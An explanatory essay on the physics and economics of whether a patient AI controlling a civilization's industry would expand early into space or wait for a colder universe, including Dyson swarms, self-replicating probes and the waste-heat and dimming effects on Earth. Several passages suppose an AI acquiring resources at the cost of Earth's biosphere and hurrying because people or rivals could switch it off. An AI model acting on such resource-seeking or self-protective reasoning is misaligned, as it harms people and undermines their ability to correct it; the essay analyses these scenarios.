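# Early space expansion or waiting for a colder universe: what a patient AI civilization would do with Earth

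## Two clocks: receding galaxies and a cooling universe

Physicists and philosophers who study the far future ask when an advanced civilization would spread through space and when it would use the resources it found there. An AI that controlled a civilization's worth of industry would face the same choices. This matters to people because an AI that cares about the far future might use up Earth quickly to launch probes towards other galaxies, or it might wait.

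The expansion of space gives a civilization one reason to hurry and one reason to wait. It is moving distant galaxies out of reach. It is also cooling the universe, and because computing can take less energy in the cold, a joule saved today may power far more computing later.

### Patience as a number

Neither process matters to an agent that cares only about the next century. Economists measure impatience with a discount rate, the fraction by which an agent lowers the value of a benefit for each year of waiting. At 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps about 1/20,000 of its value, while at a rate of zero it keeps its full value. A patient agent has a discount rate of zero or very close to it.

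Such an agent can still behave impatiently. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of losing everything it has saved. A benefit 1,000 years away is then again worth about 1/20,000 of its full value to the agent, this time because the agent will probably not be around to receive it. An AI's behaviour therefore depends on how safe it is as well as on what it values, and an observer who saw it hurry could not easily tell which was the cause.

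There are some reasons to expect low discount rates. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a mature civilization would have removed most of the dangers to itself. They also argue that an impatient civilization would never start a project lasting millions of years, so whoever acts on the largest scales is likely to be patient. They add that a mind running as software could pause and experience a wait of any length as an instant. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting moral value itself. The safety argument is the weakest of these for a newly built AI, which may face rivals or people who can switch it off.

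### Why galaxies go out of reach

Astronomers have known since the 1920s that other galaxies are receding from ours, and that more distant galaxies recede faster. They recede because the space in between is stretching, so a galaxy can recede faster than light without violating relativity, as Davis explains in *The Expanding Universe* (2025).

Distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach because the expansion of space is accelerating. If space expanded at a steady speed, a traveler could eventually reach any galaxy, just as an ant crawling along a rubber band eventually reaches the far end even if someone keeps stretching the band at a steady speed. Two teams of astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998, and physicists call its unknown cause dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy has a constant density and will eventually make cosmic distances double about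 every 12 billion years.

Expansion can limit how far a traveller ever gets, even at the speed of light. Let *a* be the scale of space relative to today, so that *a* = 1 now and *a* = 2 when distances between far-off galaxies have doubled. A light signal covers one light-year every year, but on a map of the galaxies drawn at today's distances it advances only 1/*a* light-years a year, because the real distances have grown by the factor *a*. The total distance it will ever cover on the map is the sum of 1/*a* over all future years. If *a* keeps doubling at regular intervals, the signal covers half as much of the map in each interval as in the one before, so the total is finite, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes 2.

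In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light-years. A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can in principle observe today. We still receive light that galaxies beyond this limit emitted long ago, but nothing that leaves here now will ever reach them.

The reachable universe is the region that probes launched now could still reach. Its radius is proportional to their speed, and real probes would travel slower than light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the region is a tenth as wide as it is at light speed and contains only a thousandth as much matter. The region also shrinks with time. Even at light speed, it currently loses about three galaxies a year. After roughly 150 billion years, anyone starting from here will be able to reach only the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group, which gravity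 holds together against the expansion.

### Why the cold makes computing cheaper

Faint background radiation left over from the hot early universe fills all of space. Its temperature is now about 3 kelvin (three degrees above absolute zero). As space expands, the radiation's wavelengths stretch, and longer wavelengths carry less energy, so the temperature falls as 1/*a*. Ord estimates that after 500 billion years, *a* will be about a trillion and the background radiation will be a trillionth as warm as today. An accelerating universe also contains very weak radiation associated with its own horizon, which expansion does not dilute. This radiation sets a minimum temperature of about 10^-30 kelvin, called the horizon temperature, which the universe will reach about 1.4 trillion years from now.

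The link to computing is a result by the physicist Rolf Landauer. A bit is anything with two distinguishable states, such as a switch that is up or down. Erasing it means putting it in a standard position, say down, whatever its position was before. Afterwards nobody can tell from the switch which way it used to point. The basic laws of physics do not merge two histories into one like this, so the lost distinction must pass into the surroundings as extra disorder, or entropy. This adds at least *k* ln 2 of entropy per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a constant of nature. Adding a given amount of entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes heat in proportion to *T*. Erasing one bit therefore gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, which is known as the Landauer limit.

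Erasing one bit in a room on Earth takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules or so. At the temperature of today's cosmic background radiation, the minimum is about a hundredth of that, so one joule can erase some 4 × 10^22 bits. If kept for 500 billion years, the same joule could erase a trillion times as many. At the horizon temperature, Sandberg and colleagues put the possible gain at a factor of 10^30. A refrigerator does not remove the need to wait, because pumping heat out of a cold computer into warmer surroundings takes energy. Running a computer cold takes the least energy when its surroundings are already cold.

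Much of computing can be done without erasing information. An adding machine that turns 3 and 5 into 8 loses information, since 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A machine that keeps the 3 alongside the 8 can run backwards and recover the 5. In reversible computation, every step can be undone in this way. The machine stores its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps to restore its working memory to its initial state. In principle, the calculation itself then uses no energy, however warm the surroundings.

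Even reversible computers must erase some information. Sandberg and colleagues point out that preparing each blank bit of new memory takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, and that correcting errors requires erasing the record of them. A machine can move that record into spare memory, but it must clear that memory before using it again. Reversible computation therefore allows more computation per unit of energy, but temperature still matters. No one knows how much of a far-future civilization's energy would go to erasure, and the smaller the share, the weaker the case for waiting. Ord also treats the gain from cold as an upper bound, since hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures may be impossible.

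Once distances double every 12 billion years, the universe cools so slowly that waiting a year lets a joule erase only about one part in 17 billion more bits. An agent that discounts the future by more than that, even by one part in ten billion a year, does better to use its energy at once. The agent in the waiting scenarios must therefore be far more patient than any human.

### Acquiring and spending

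A patient AI has reason to acquire resources early, because galaxies are receding, and to use them late, because the universe is cooling. Much confusion about what such an AI would do comes from treating these as one decision. Acquiring a resource means reaching it and controlling it. Using it means consuming its negentropy, which is how far it is from its most disordered state and therefore how much work or information erasure it can still support. An AI could quickly take control of a galaxy and then leave it nearly idle for a trillion years.

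Four combinations are possible, and they would look quite different from Earth.

| Acquire | Spend | What people on Earth would see |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | Industry spreads through the solar system and keeps running at full power, with Earth as raw material or in the path of the waste heat. |
| Early | Late | A burst of mining and launches, then quiet. Earth's fate depends mostly on the burst. |
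| Late | Early | The AI runs hard on what it already holds near home and sends out few probes or none. |
| Late | Late | Very little happens for a very long time, and Earth carries on unless the AI has some other reason to interfere. |

In practice, a civilization can't completely separate gathering resources early from using them later. Launching probes takes energy and material at today's temperature, so expanding early means using some resources now, and the first available are the planets of the solar system.

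Resources can also drain away while nobody uses them. Bostrom describes suns that light and heat "empty rooms", and counts their output as a loss to every civilization that might have used it. The size of the loss depends on technology. A typical star radiates away less than a thousandth of its mass over its lifetime, so the wasted starlight matters little to an agent that can release the energy in matter by other means, such as dropping the matter into black holes. An agent that can run only on starlight is losing its entire energy supply, which gives it a reason to build collectors early whether or not galaxies are receding.

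### Why an AI would want galaxies

These considerations apply only to an AI that has a use for more matter and energy. The usual reason to expect an AI to want more is that resources help with nearly any goal. They can support more happy minds, or provide more processing and storage for an AI that seeks knowledge. Even an agent that values actions over outcomes needs energy to act. Theorists call acquiring resources a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that agents with very different final goals would pursue it as a means to their own ends.

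Sandberg and colleagues explicitly assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". This holds best for an agent with linear values, for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem, or to keep a particular city running well, might need very little, and past some point another galaxy would add almost nothing. If an AI valued knowledge only when its whole civilization shared it, galaxies that cosmic expansion will cut off from one another would be worth much less. An AI could also value Earth's forests and people for themselves, in which case taking the planet apart would destroy what it wanted. The argument doesn't establish which of these descriptions would fit a real system.

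### How firm the ground is

The physics of erasure and of stretching light is well established. The forecast is less certain, because it extends 1.4 trillion years, about a hundred times the present age of the universe, and cosmologists disagree about whether dark energy is constant even today.

The dispute comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. An analysis of its first three years of data suggested that dark energy is weakening. According to Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is more confident that the team has misread its data than the team is that its result is not a fluke. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) puts the strength of the evidence at 3.1 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending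 on the data used. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) accepts that changing dark energy fits the data better, but not that the analyses show dark energy really changes. A second project, the Dark Energy Survey, has published final results that "don't quite fit the leading theory", according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

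That is too little to discard the standard forecast, but enough to ask what would replace it. If dark energy weakened but the expansion still accelerated forever, the forecast would stay roughly the same, and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. If the acceleration stopped for good and space kept expanding, the limit on reachable galaxies would disappear and cooling would slow, so both reasons for caring about timing would weaken. A collapse, which Schilling reports as a remote possibility, would reverse the cooling, because shrinking space heats the background radiation. An agent that waited too long would then get less computation from its stored energy every year. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that if dark energy grows stronger and eventually tears matter apart, a civilization should use its resources before the end, though they expect that end to be far enough off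 for a long wait to be worthwhile.

The conjectures about motive are less well supported than the physics. They assume an AI that pursues the same goals for billions of years and gets what it values from computation. Sandberg and colleagues concede that if energy could produce value in some other way, that value would no longer depend on temperature and the AI would lose its reason to wait. Astronomers have never seen a civilization expand between galaxies or wait for the universe to cool, and no AI has ever had that choice.

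## Launching from the solar system within decades, and what that does to Earth

A patient AI that wanted galaxies would first need an industry able to launch probes at them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how quickly such an industry could grow from a small start. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If humans could send probes to every reachable galaxy within decades of starting, civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. An AI in charge of enough machinery could follow the same plan, since the plan doesn't depend on who carries it out.

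Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows without claiming that anyone yet knows how to build it. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task that can be done.

### The probe

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, mines it, and builds copies of itself and further industry. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI. They reason that an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, is already a solar-powered machine for building something enormous. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

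Most of a probe's weight is fuel for slowing down. A rocket has to carry its braking fuel from the start, and braking that fuel takes more fuel, so the mass rises exponentially with speed. A nuclear fission probe has to weigh 35 tonnes to bring 30 grams to a stop from half the speed of light. Fusion releases about four times as much energy per kilogram, and a 15-tonne fusion probe can stop from 80% of light speed. An antimatter rocket could stop from 99% with a total mass of 5 kilograms. A fourth design has no main rocket and coasts towards very distant galaxies, relying on the expansion of space to slow it relative to them.

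Dust is the main danger on the way. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Using an estimate of the dust between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive, which they round up to 40. At lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough. Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way, so the probes may have to start from staging posts outside it.

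### Taking Mercury apart

Launching so many probes takes the power of a star. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and the plan is to capture this with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors in separate orbits. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) notes that a solid shell would be mechanically and gravitationally unstable. Mercury is a convenient source of material because it is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. Half its mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make a layer of 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equal to half a millimetre of iron.

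The mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would supply about three gigawatts, as much as a few large power stations. Machines use that power to dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers. Factories turn half of the material into collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to speed up the digging.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and that each load takes five years to become working collectors. Lifting the material for one square metre of collector takes about 70 megajoules, which an existing square metre supplies in less than three days. A collector can therefore power the lifting of material for hundreds more before the first is ready. Once growth is steady, power rises more than a hundredfold every five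 years, which is equivalent to doubling every eight or nine months.

At that pace Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Changing the details matters less than one might expect, because a poor start adds only a few cycles of exponential growth.

### Where the six hours come from

Coilguns, lasers or particle beams then accelerate the probes. A 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% of light speed carries 9 × 10^20 joules, more than humanity uses in a year. Sending two to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into power, and the launchers turn half of that into motion, which leaves 6.3 × 10^25 watts. At that rate, the swarm supplies the energy for all the launches in six hours.

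| Braking | Probe mass | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Energy per probe | Galaxies | Probes | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 4.9 × 10^20 J | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 9.0 × 10^20 J | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 3.2 × 10^18 J | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
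| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 5.5 × 10^17 J | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

The antimatter row includes the energy needed to make the fuel, assuming none is lost in production. The preprint lists an energy ten times higher for the rocketless probe, but this must be an error, because the total for the whole launch is consistent with the value given here.

Launch speed matters more than the earlier rule of thumb suggests, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands. Probes that leave at half light speed can reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light-years away, while those that leave at 99% of light speed can reach about 13 billion.

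The six-hour estimate also assumes that the collectors hardly ever shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives a formula for collectors in random orbits, which do shade one another. If their total area equals that of the full sphere, they catch 63% of the light and the fusion launch takes nine and a half hours, a negligible delay for a civilization planning for billions of years.

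### Weak points in the plan

Heat is a much bigger problem. Power that reaches Mercury and doesn't leave with the launched material turns into heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman calculates that if the Sun's whole output went into Mercury, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it all away, far above the highest known melting point of about 4,000 K.

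The 97,000 K figure is too pessimistic because the mining doesn't need that much power, but the four-year schedule would still make the surface far too hot. Removing most of the planet in that time at the assumed efficiency takes an average of about 10^23 watts. If the nine-tenths of that power that does no lifting ends up as heat at the surface, the temperature there is around 13,000 K.

Mining at lower temperatures takes longer. thequantummilkman assumes that half of the power lifts material and half becomes heat. On that assumption, lifting all of Mercury takes about 50 years at 4,000 K, some 850 years at 2,000 K, where rock and iron melt, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior doesn't help much, because heat spreads through rock far too slowly.

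The best reply is that the swarm could use less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts, far lighter than half a millimetre of iron. If 1% of the planet were enough, lifting it would take less than 2% of the energy, or about 14 years at 2,000 K. Asteroids could also supply material, and their gravity is so weak that lifting it would produce little heat. The asteroid belt holds a little under 1% of Mercury's mass. So dismantling the whole planet in 31 years isn't feasible, but a lighter swarm might still be possible within decades.

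Mirrors and lenses also can't heat a target above the temperature of the light's source, about 5,800 K for the Sun, because heat doesn't flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. For a target the size of Mercury, this caps the delivered power at roughly 1/80,000 of the Sun's output. The limit rules out one of thequantummilkman's suggestions, boiling the planet away at 97,000 K with mirrors alone. Armstrong and Sandberg's design avoids the limit because its collectors first turn sunlight into useful work, which can power a laser or microwave beam that isn't bound by the Sun's temperature. The target receiving the beam would still have the heat problem.

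Replication is harder to judge. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg point to bacteria, acorns and a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. But an acorn grows in soil that other organisms have prepared, and it makes wood rather than computer chips. The only system known to make all of its own machinery is the industrial economy, which has hundreds of branches and millions of workers. Fitting the equivalent into 30 grams is the plan's boldest assumption. With the 500-tonne replicator, the fusion launch takes 11,400 years instead of six hours, which is short for a patient agent but no longer a brief burst.

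Materials are less of a worry. In an undergraduate study, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) prefers Mars to Mercury, partly because iron makes up only about 1% of Mercury's crust. Most of Mercury's iron is in its core, but aluminium and magnesium make up another 17% of the crust, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow for early collectors that contain little iron.

They consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the most vulnerable. They assume that fission rockets reach 90% of the theoretical efficiency. At 50%, the rocket equation makes each probe about a hundred times heavier, and the launch takes two days instead of half an hour. Dust could be a bigger problem. If it were ten times thicker, the number of probes needed per galaxy at 99% of light speed would rise from 31 to almost 10^15. Shielding or slower probes might avoid this.

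The launchers have had little scrutiny. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that they don't go into technical detail, but argue that so many designs exist that at least one should work. But even a launch track as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at nearly 10,000 times Earth's gravity to reach half the speed of light, and at about 40 times that rate to reach 99%.

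Taking more time or using more energy would get around most of these problems, but not replication, because the growth can't start without it.

### How Earth comes into it

The plan needs only a first shipment of machinery from Earth. If an AI already had compact machines that could replicate on bare rock, people might notice little until the sky began to dim.

No such machines exist, and the industry that would have to develop them is on Earth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast industry could grow once AI could do all the cognitive work that humans do, including controlling robots. Building more factories is of limited use today because there aren't enough workers to staff them, but in a fully automated economy, factories could also make the workers. Binder uses official US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate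 the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He finds that output would double about once a year, using 2017 production methods and no new inventions.

That is a maximum for an economy that reinvests almost everything. Reinvesting half would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring it closer to two years. For an economy that starts with as few robots as today's, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

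Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, interviewed Binder about this work. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder has shown that such an explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Current robot production is far from it. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Annual output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most of the machines can't yet do much useful work. Output of robotic arms takes about eight years to double.

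An AI that wanted to launch probes would need only enough industry on Earth to build the first replicators, not a hundredfold larger economy. The damage to Earth depends largely on how many times the economy doubles here before growth moves into space, and an AI might want many doublings for other reasons, such as more computing power or protection against rivals.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, however clean its source. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 6,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity uses, so the heat from industry is negligible today. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates it at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added.

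A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction *f* of the absorbed sunlight, the new temperature is therefore (1 + *f*)^(1/4) times the old one. Earth's average is now about 288 K, or 15 °C. If energy use doubles every year from today's level, waste heat alone causes the following warming.

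| Years | Industrial power | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^13 W | 0.02% | 0.01 K |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^15 W | 1% | 0.8 K |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10^16 W | 9% | 6 K |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10^16 W | 17% | 12 K |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10^16 W | 68% | 40 K |
| 12.5 | 1.2 × 10^17 W | 100% | 54 K |

For the first six years, industrial heat adds less warming than the global warming that has already happened, but over the next seven the added warming becomes fatal. Balbi and Lingam take 6 K as a level at which rapid warming could make biodiversity collapse worldwide, and they cite work suggesting that 12 K would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Near 42 K of warming, reached just after year twelve, a planet may enter a moist greenhouse state and start to lose its water to space. When industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight, Earth's average temperature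 settles at about 69 °C.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, and the important ones increase the warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam tested their model against published climate simulations of waste heat in industrial regions, and it gave 0.36 K of warming where the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

On the other hand, the oceans take time to warm. At double the present heat load, the top hundred metres would at first warm by about a degree every two weeks. The whole ocean would take about a year and a half to warm by a degree, so the temperatures in the later rows would arrive somewhat after the dates given. Some of them could be avoided if industry stopped growing in time.

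Slower growth mainly delays the outcome. Reaching the last row takes about 12.5 doublings, which is 21 years if each doubling takes 20 months and 25 years if each takes two years. It takes about 380 years at 2.3% a year, the growth rate Do the Math uses in an older version of the argument. DSHR (2026) describes a current version by Nachtrieb and Smith, who call this ceiling the Kelvin limit. They project that AI's electricity demand will match the rest of the world's by about 2050, which is far slower growth than Binder's.

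The table assumes energy sources that add new heat to Earth, such as nuclear power, fossil fuel or power beamed down from space. Industry that ran only on sunlight already falling on Earth would add much less heat, because Earth absorbs most of that light anyway. The extra heat would come from dark panels absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, even a planet covered in perfectly black panels would warm by only about 27 K. But if the panels turned 20% of the light into electricity, an AI that switched to solar power to keep Earth cool would have to cover every continent with them by about year eight, displacing forests and farms.

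### Earth's matter and oceans

Earth is a poor source of material for a quick launch. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about seven times as much energy as lifting it off Mercury, and the material would have to pass through an atmosphere. Taking the whole planet apart would need more than a hundred times as much energy as taking Mercury apart, with the same heat problem on a larger scale. Earth has 18 times the mass of Mercury, which could make it attractive to an AI that wanted as much material as it could get. But Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets, and Mercury alone provides that.

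Fueling the probes would also leave the oceans almost unchanged. A fusion probe burns deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, and the sea contains several thousand times as much as 1.5 billion probes would need.

Factories on Earth are more dangerous. They need sites, ore and cooling, and people and other species already occupy the best places. Seawater is the obvious coolant for an industry that produces more heat than the air can carry away, but water returned tens of degrees warmer kills most of what lives in it. Even if an AI didn't want Earth's atoms, digging up and building over enough of the surface would destroy the biosphere years before anyone could start to dismantle the planet.

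### Sunlight blocked by the swarm

A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun lies between the Sun and Earth. Most of the dimming of Earth's sunlight would come within about four years, because most of the swarm's material leaves Mercury in the last four years of mining. With 63% of the light blocked and not replaced, Earth's average temperature would be about −49 °C under the fourth-root law.

Earth would probably stay warmer than that, because the swarm has to radiate away the energy it captures, so Earth would receive infrared in place of visible light. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions and kept running, Earth might get about as much energy as before. But photosynthesis needs visible light, so farming and most of the food chain would fail in the dimmed light even if the oceans stayed liquid.

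A builder could leave a gap in the swarm to keep the whole disc of the Sun visible from Earth. The gap would have to cover about one part in 70,000 of the swarm and follow Earth around its orbit, so collectors would need to turn edge-on or change course as they crossed it. Whether an AI would make even that small sacrifice depends on its values and its rivals.

The other option is to build further out. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, studied swarms of solar panels, which work badly when hot, and found that only a swarm beyond Earth's orbit could keep its panels cool enough and still allow life on Earth. Such a swarm would let sunlight reach Earth but send some of its own heat back inwards, so a complete one would require people to control the planet's temperature artificially. Peters's partial version, 2.13 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would cover 22% of the sky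 around the Sun, according to pv magazine. It would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 K. That warming is serious, roughly what the world is heading for now, but civilization and most of the biosphere could plausibly survive it. With this swarm's power, the six-hour launch would take about two days.

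## What a delay costs, and when a later launch arrives first

The delays in the launch plan hardly matter to a patient AI. Even with the heaviest replicator, which stretches the launch to 11,400 years, it would lose only about 0.0002% of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. Galaxies go out of reach so slowly that a million years of preparation can be worthwhile if it produces a better probe.

### The loss each year

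A light signal sent now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, measured at today's distances. A signal sent next year misses the first year of that journey, which covers one light-year. The limit therefore moves in by one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the volume shrinks about three times as fast, in proportion, as the radius does:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10

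The reachable universe loses roughly one part in 5 billion a year, according to Ord. The proportion is the same for a probe travelling at a slower constant speed. At half the speed of light, the reachable region has half the radius, and that radius shrinks half as fast.

Published estimates of how many galaxies this represents differ. Ord estimates 0.0009 galaxies in each cube a million light-years across. That gives 17.5 billion within the limit, which he rounds to 20 billion, and about three in the thin shell lost each year. Armstrong and Sandberg's total is 4.1 billion, because they count only galaxies that a coasting probe launched at 99% of light speed can reach, which is about half the volume, and assume about half the density of galaxies. At their density, the shell lost each year at the light-speed limit would contain about 1.4 galaxies. Galaxies vary enormously in size, so these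 counts depend heavily on how many small, faint ones are included. The percentage lost is the better guide to whether a delay is worthwhile because it doesn't depend on that choice.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 in the Local Group |

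The rows from a million years on come from Ord. He finds that they hold for almost any speed above 2% of light speed. The exception is the last row, because the Local Group is cut off sooner for slow probes. At 2% of light speed, this happens after about 80 billion years.

Stars also burn down during a delay, but the Sun turns only about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass into radiation each year. An agent that can extract energy from matter itself therefore loses about 2,700 times more to receding galaxies than to wasted sunlight.

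The two losses are much closer in size for an agent that can use only starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a year's delay wastes about a ten-billionth of its light. Together with the loss from expansion, this is still less than three parts in 10 billion a year. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so a year's delay wastes a smaller share of their light.

### Why safety outweighs speed

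Even a small percentage of the universe is enormous. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10^13 stars, and that each could power computers performing 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay would then prevent about 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 for every second of delay. Even counting only biological humans, with 10 billion living around each star, the loss is more than 10^13 lives a second.

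Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should still put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. An existential catastrophe, which destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripples its prospects, would forfeit all the lives that could have followed, and not only those that would have fitted into a delay. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he reckons that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By Ord's figures for the expansion of the universe, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

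Bostrom counts the lives that stars could have supported during the delay, while Ord counts the galaxies that move out of our reach. An agent that doesn't depend on starlight could support most of those lives later, but the loss of the galaxies would be permanent.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create extra people isn't a loss. People alive today would benefit only if they lived long enough, so speed would matter as well as safety. An AI designed to serve only people alive today could therefore have a reason to hurry that an AI concerned with all possible lives would lack.

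*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that uses the count of 4 billion galaxies, applies similar reasoning to the decision to build AI at all. It argues that humanity could wait 1,000 years before creating superintelligence and still claim far more of the universe than it would get as the junior partner of AIs built now. It adds that people create nearly all the existential risks on that timescale, and that a society able to enforce such a long pause could probably control those risks too. The last step seems too quick to me, since an institution strong enough to police research for 1,000 years could itself be a danger. But the expansion of space is no objection to the plan, because a 1,000-year delay would put only 0.00002% of the galaxies out of reach.

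If waiting exposes an AI to a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, its expected loss from that danger is over 5,000 times its loss from the expansion of the universe. An AI in a great hurry to launch would therefore more likely be responding to a threat, such as a rival, than to the loss of galaxies.

### Waiting for a faster probe

Better probes are another reason to wait. Suppose one probe leaves now at speed *v*₁, and a faster one leaves *d* years later at speed *v*₂. They are going to the same target, *L* light-years away. Measuring speeds as fractions of light speed and ignoring expansion, Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows that the later probe arrives first if

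*d* < *L* (1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂)

Over a billion light-years, a probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed takes about 9 million years less than one at 99%. If developing the faster probe delays its launch by a million years, it still arrives about 8 million years earlier. The same improvement in speed makes up for a delay of up to about 23,000 years on a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, and about two weeks on a trip to the nearest star system.

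Waiting for a faster probe gains more when the first probe is slow. If it takes 1,000 years to develop a probe that travels at 80% of light speed instead of 50%, the slower probe, launched at the start, stays ahead for only about 1,300 light-years, a small part of the Milky Way.

A patient AI without rivals has little reason to care about arriving first. It cares more about how much matter it can reach in total, and a long wait for faster probes can increase that total. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes launched at 50% of light speed could reach regions containing 6.3 × 10^50 kilograms of matter, while probes launched at 99% could reach 2.3 × 10^52, about 36 times as much. By Ord's figures for the expansion of the universe, the faster probes could leave some 20 billion years later and still reach as much as the slower ones launched today. Most of this matter is dark matter and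 thin gas that may be useless, but the ratio is the same for stars.

That comparison understates the reach of slow probes, because it assumes that they coast after a single launch, losing speed as space expands. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong in which a probe stops every billion years to gather material and accelerate again. At 50% of light speed, this increases its range by 86%, enough to reach more than six times as much matter. If both probes could keep up their speed, one travelling at 99% of light speed would reach about eight times as much matter as one at 50%, instead of 36 times as much. That would still justify waiting more than 10 billion years.

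A probe that maintains its speed can reach farther by launching a year later if the delay raises its speed by more than one part in 16.5 billion, because the radius of the reachable universe shrinks by that proportion each year. At half of light speed, the required gain is about 9 millimetres a second.

But probes have less speed left to gain as they approach the speed of light. A probe that can already sustain 99% of light speed can gain at most 1% more range, which justifies a delay of no more than about 165 million years. Research might stop producing useful improvements long before then.

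An AI could also launch slow probes now and faster ones later. With a Dyson swarm already in place, a launch takes hours or days, so skipping the first one would save little. Early settlements would also protect the AI's plans against a disaster at home. Launching both seems better than waiting, provided the AI is confident in the instructions it sends.

Mistakes in those instructions could be permanent. A probe that travels more than about 8.2 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, can never get a signal back to its starting point, and seven-eighths of the reachable universe lies beyond that distance. Ord adds that a civilization's values could drift over billions of years until its outposts were pursuing entirely different goals. Taking longer to get the instructions right could therefore be worth more than building a faster engine.

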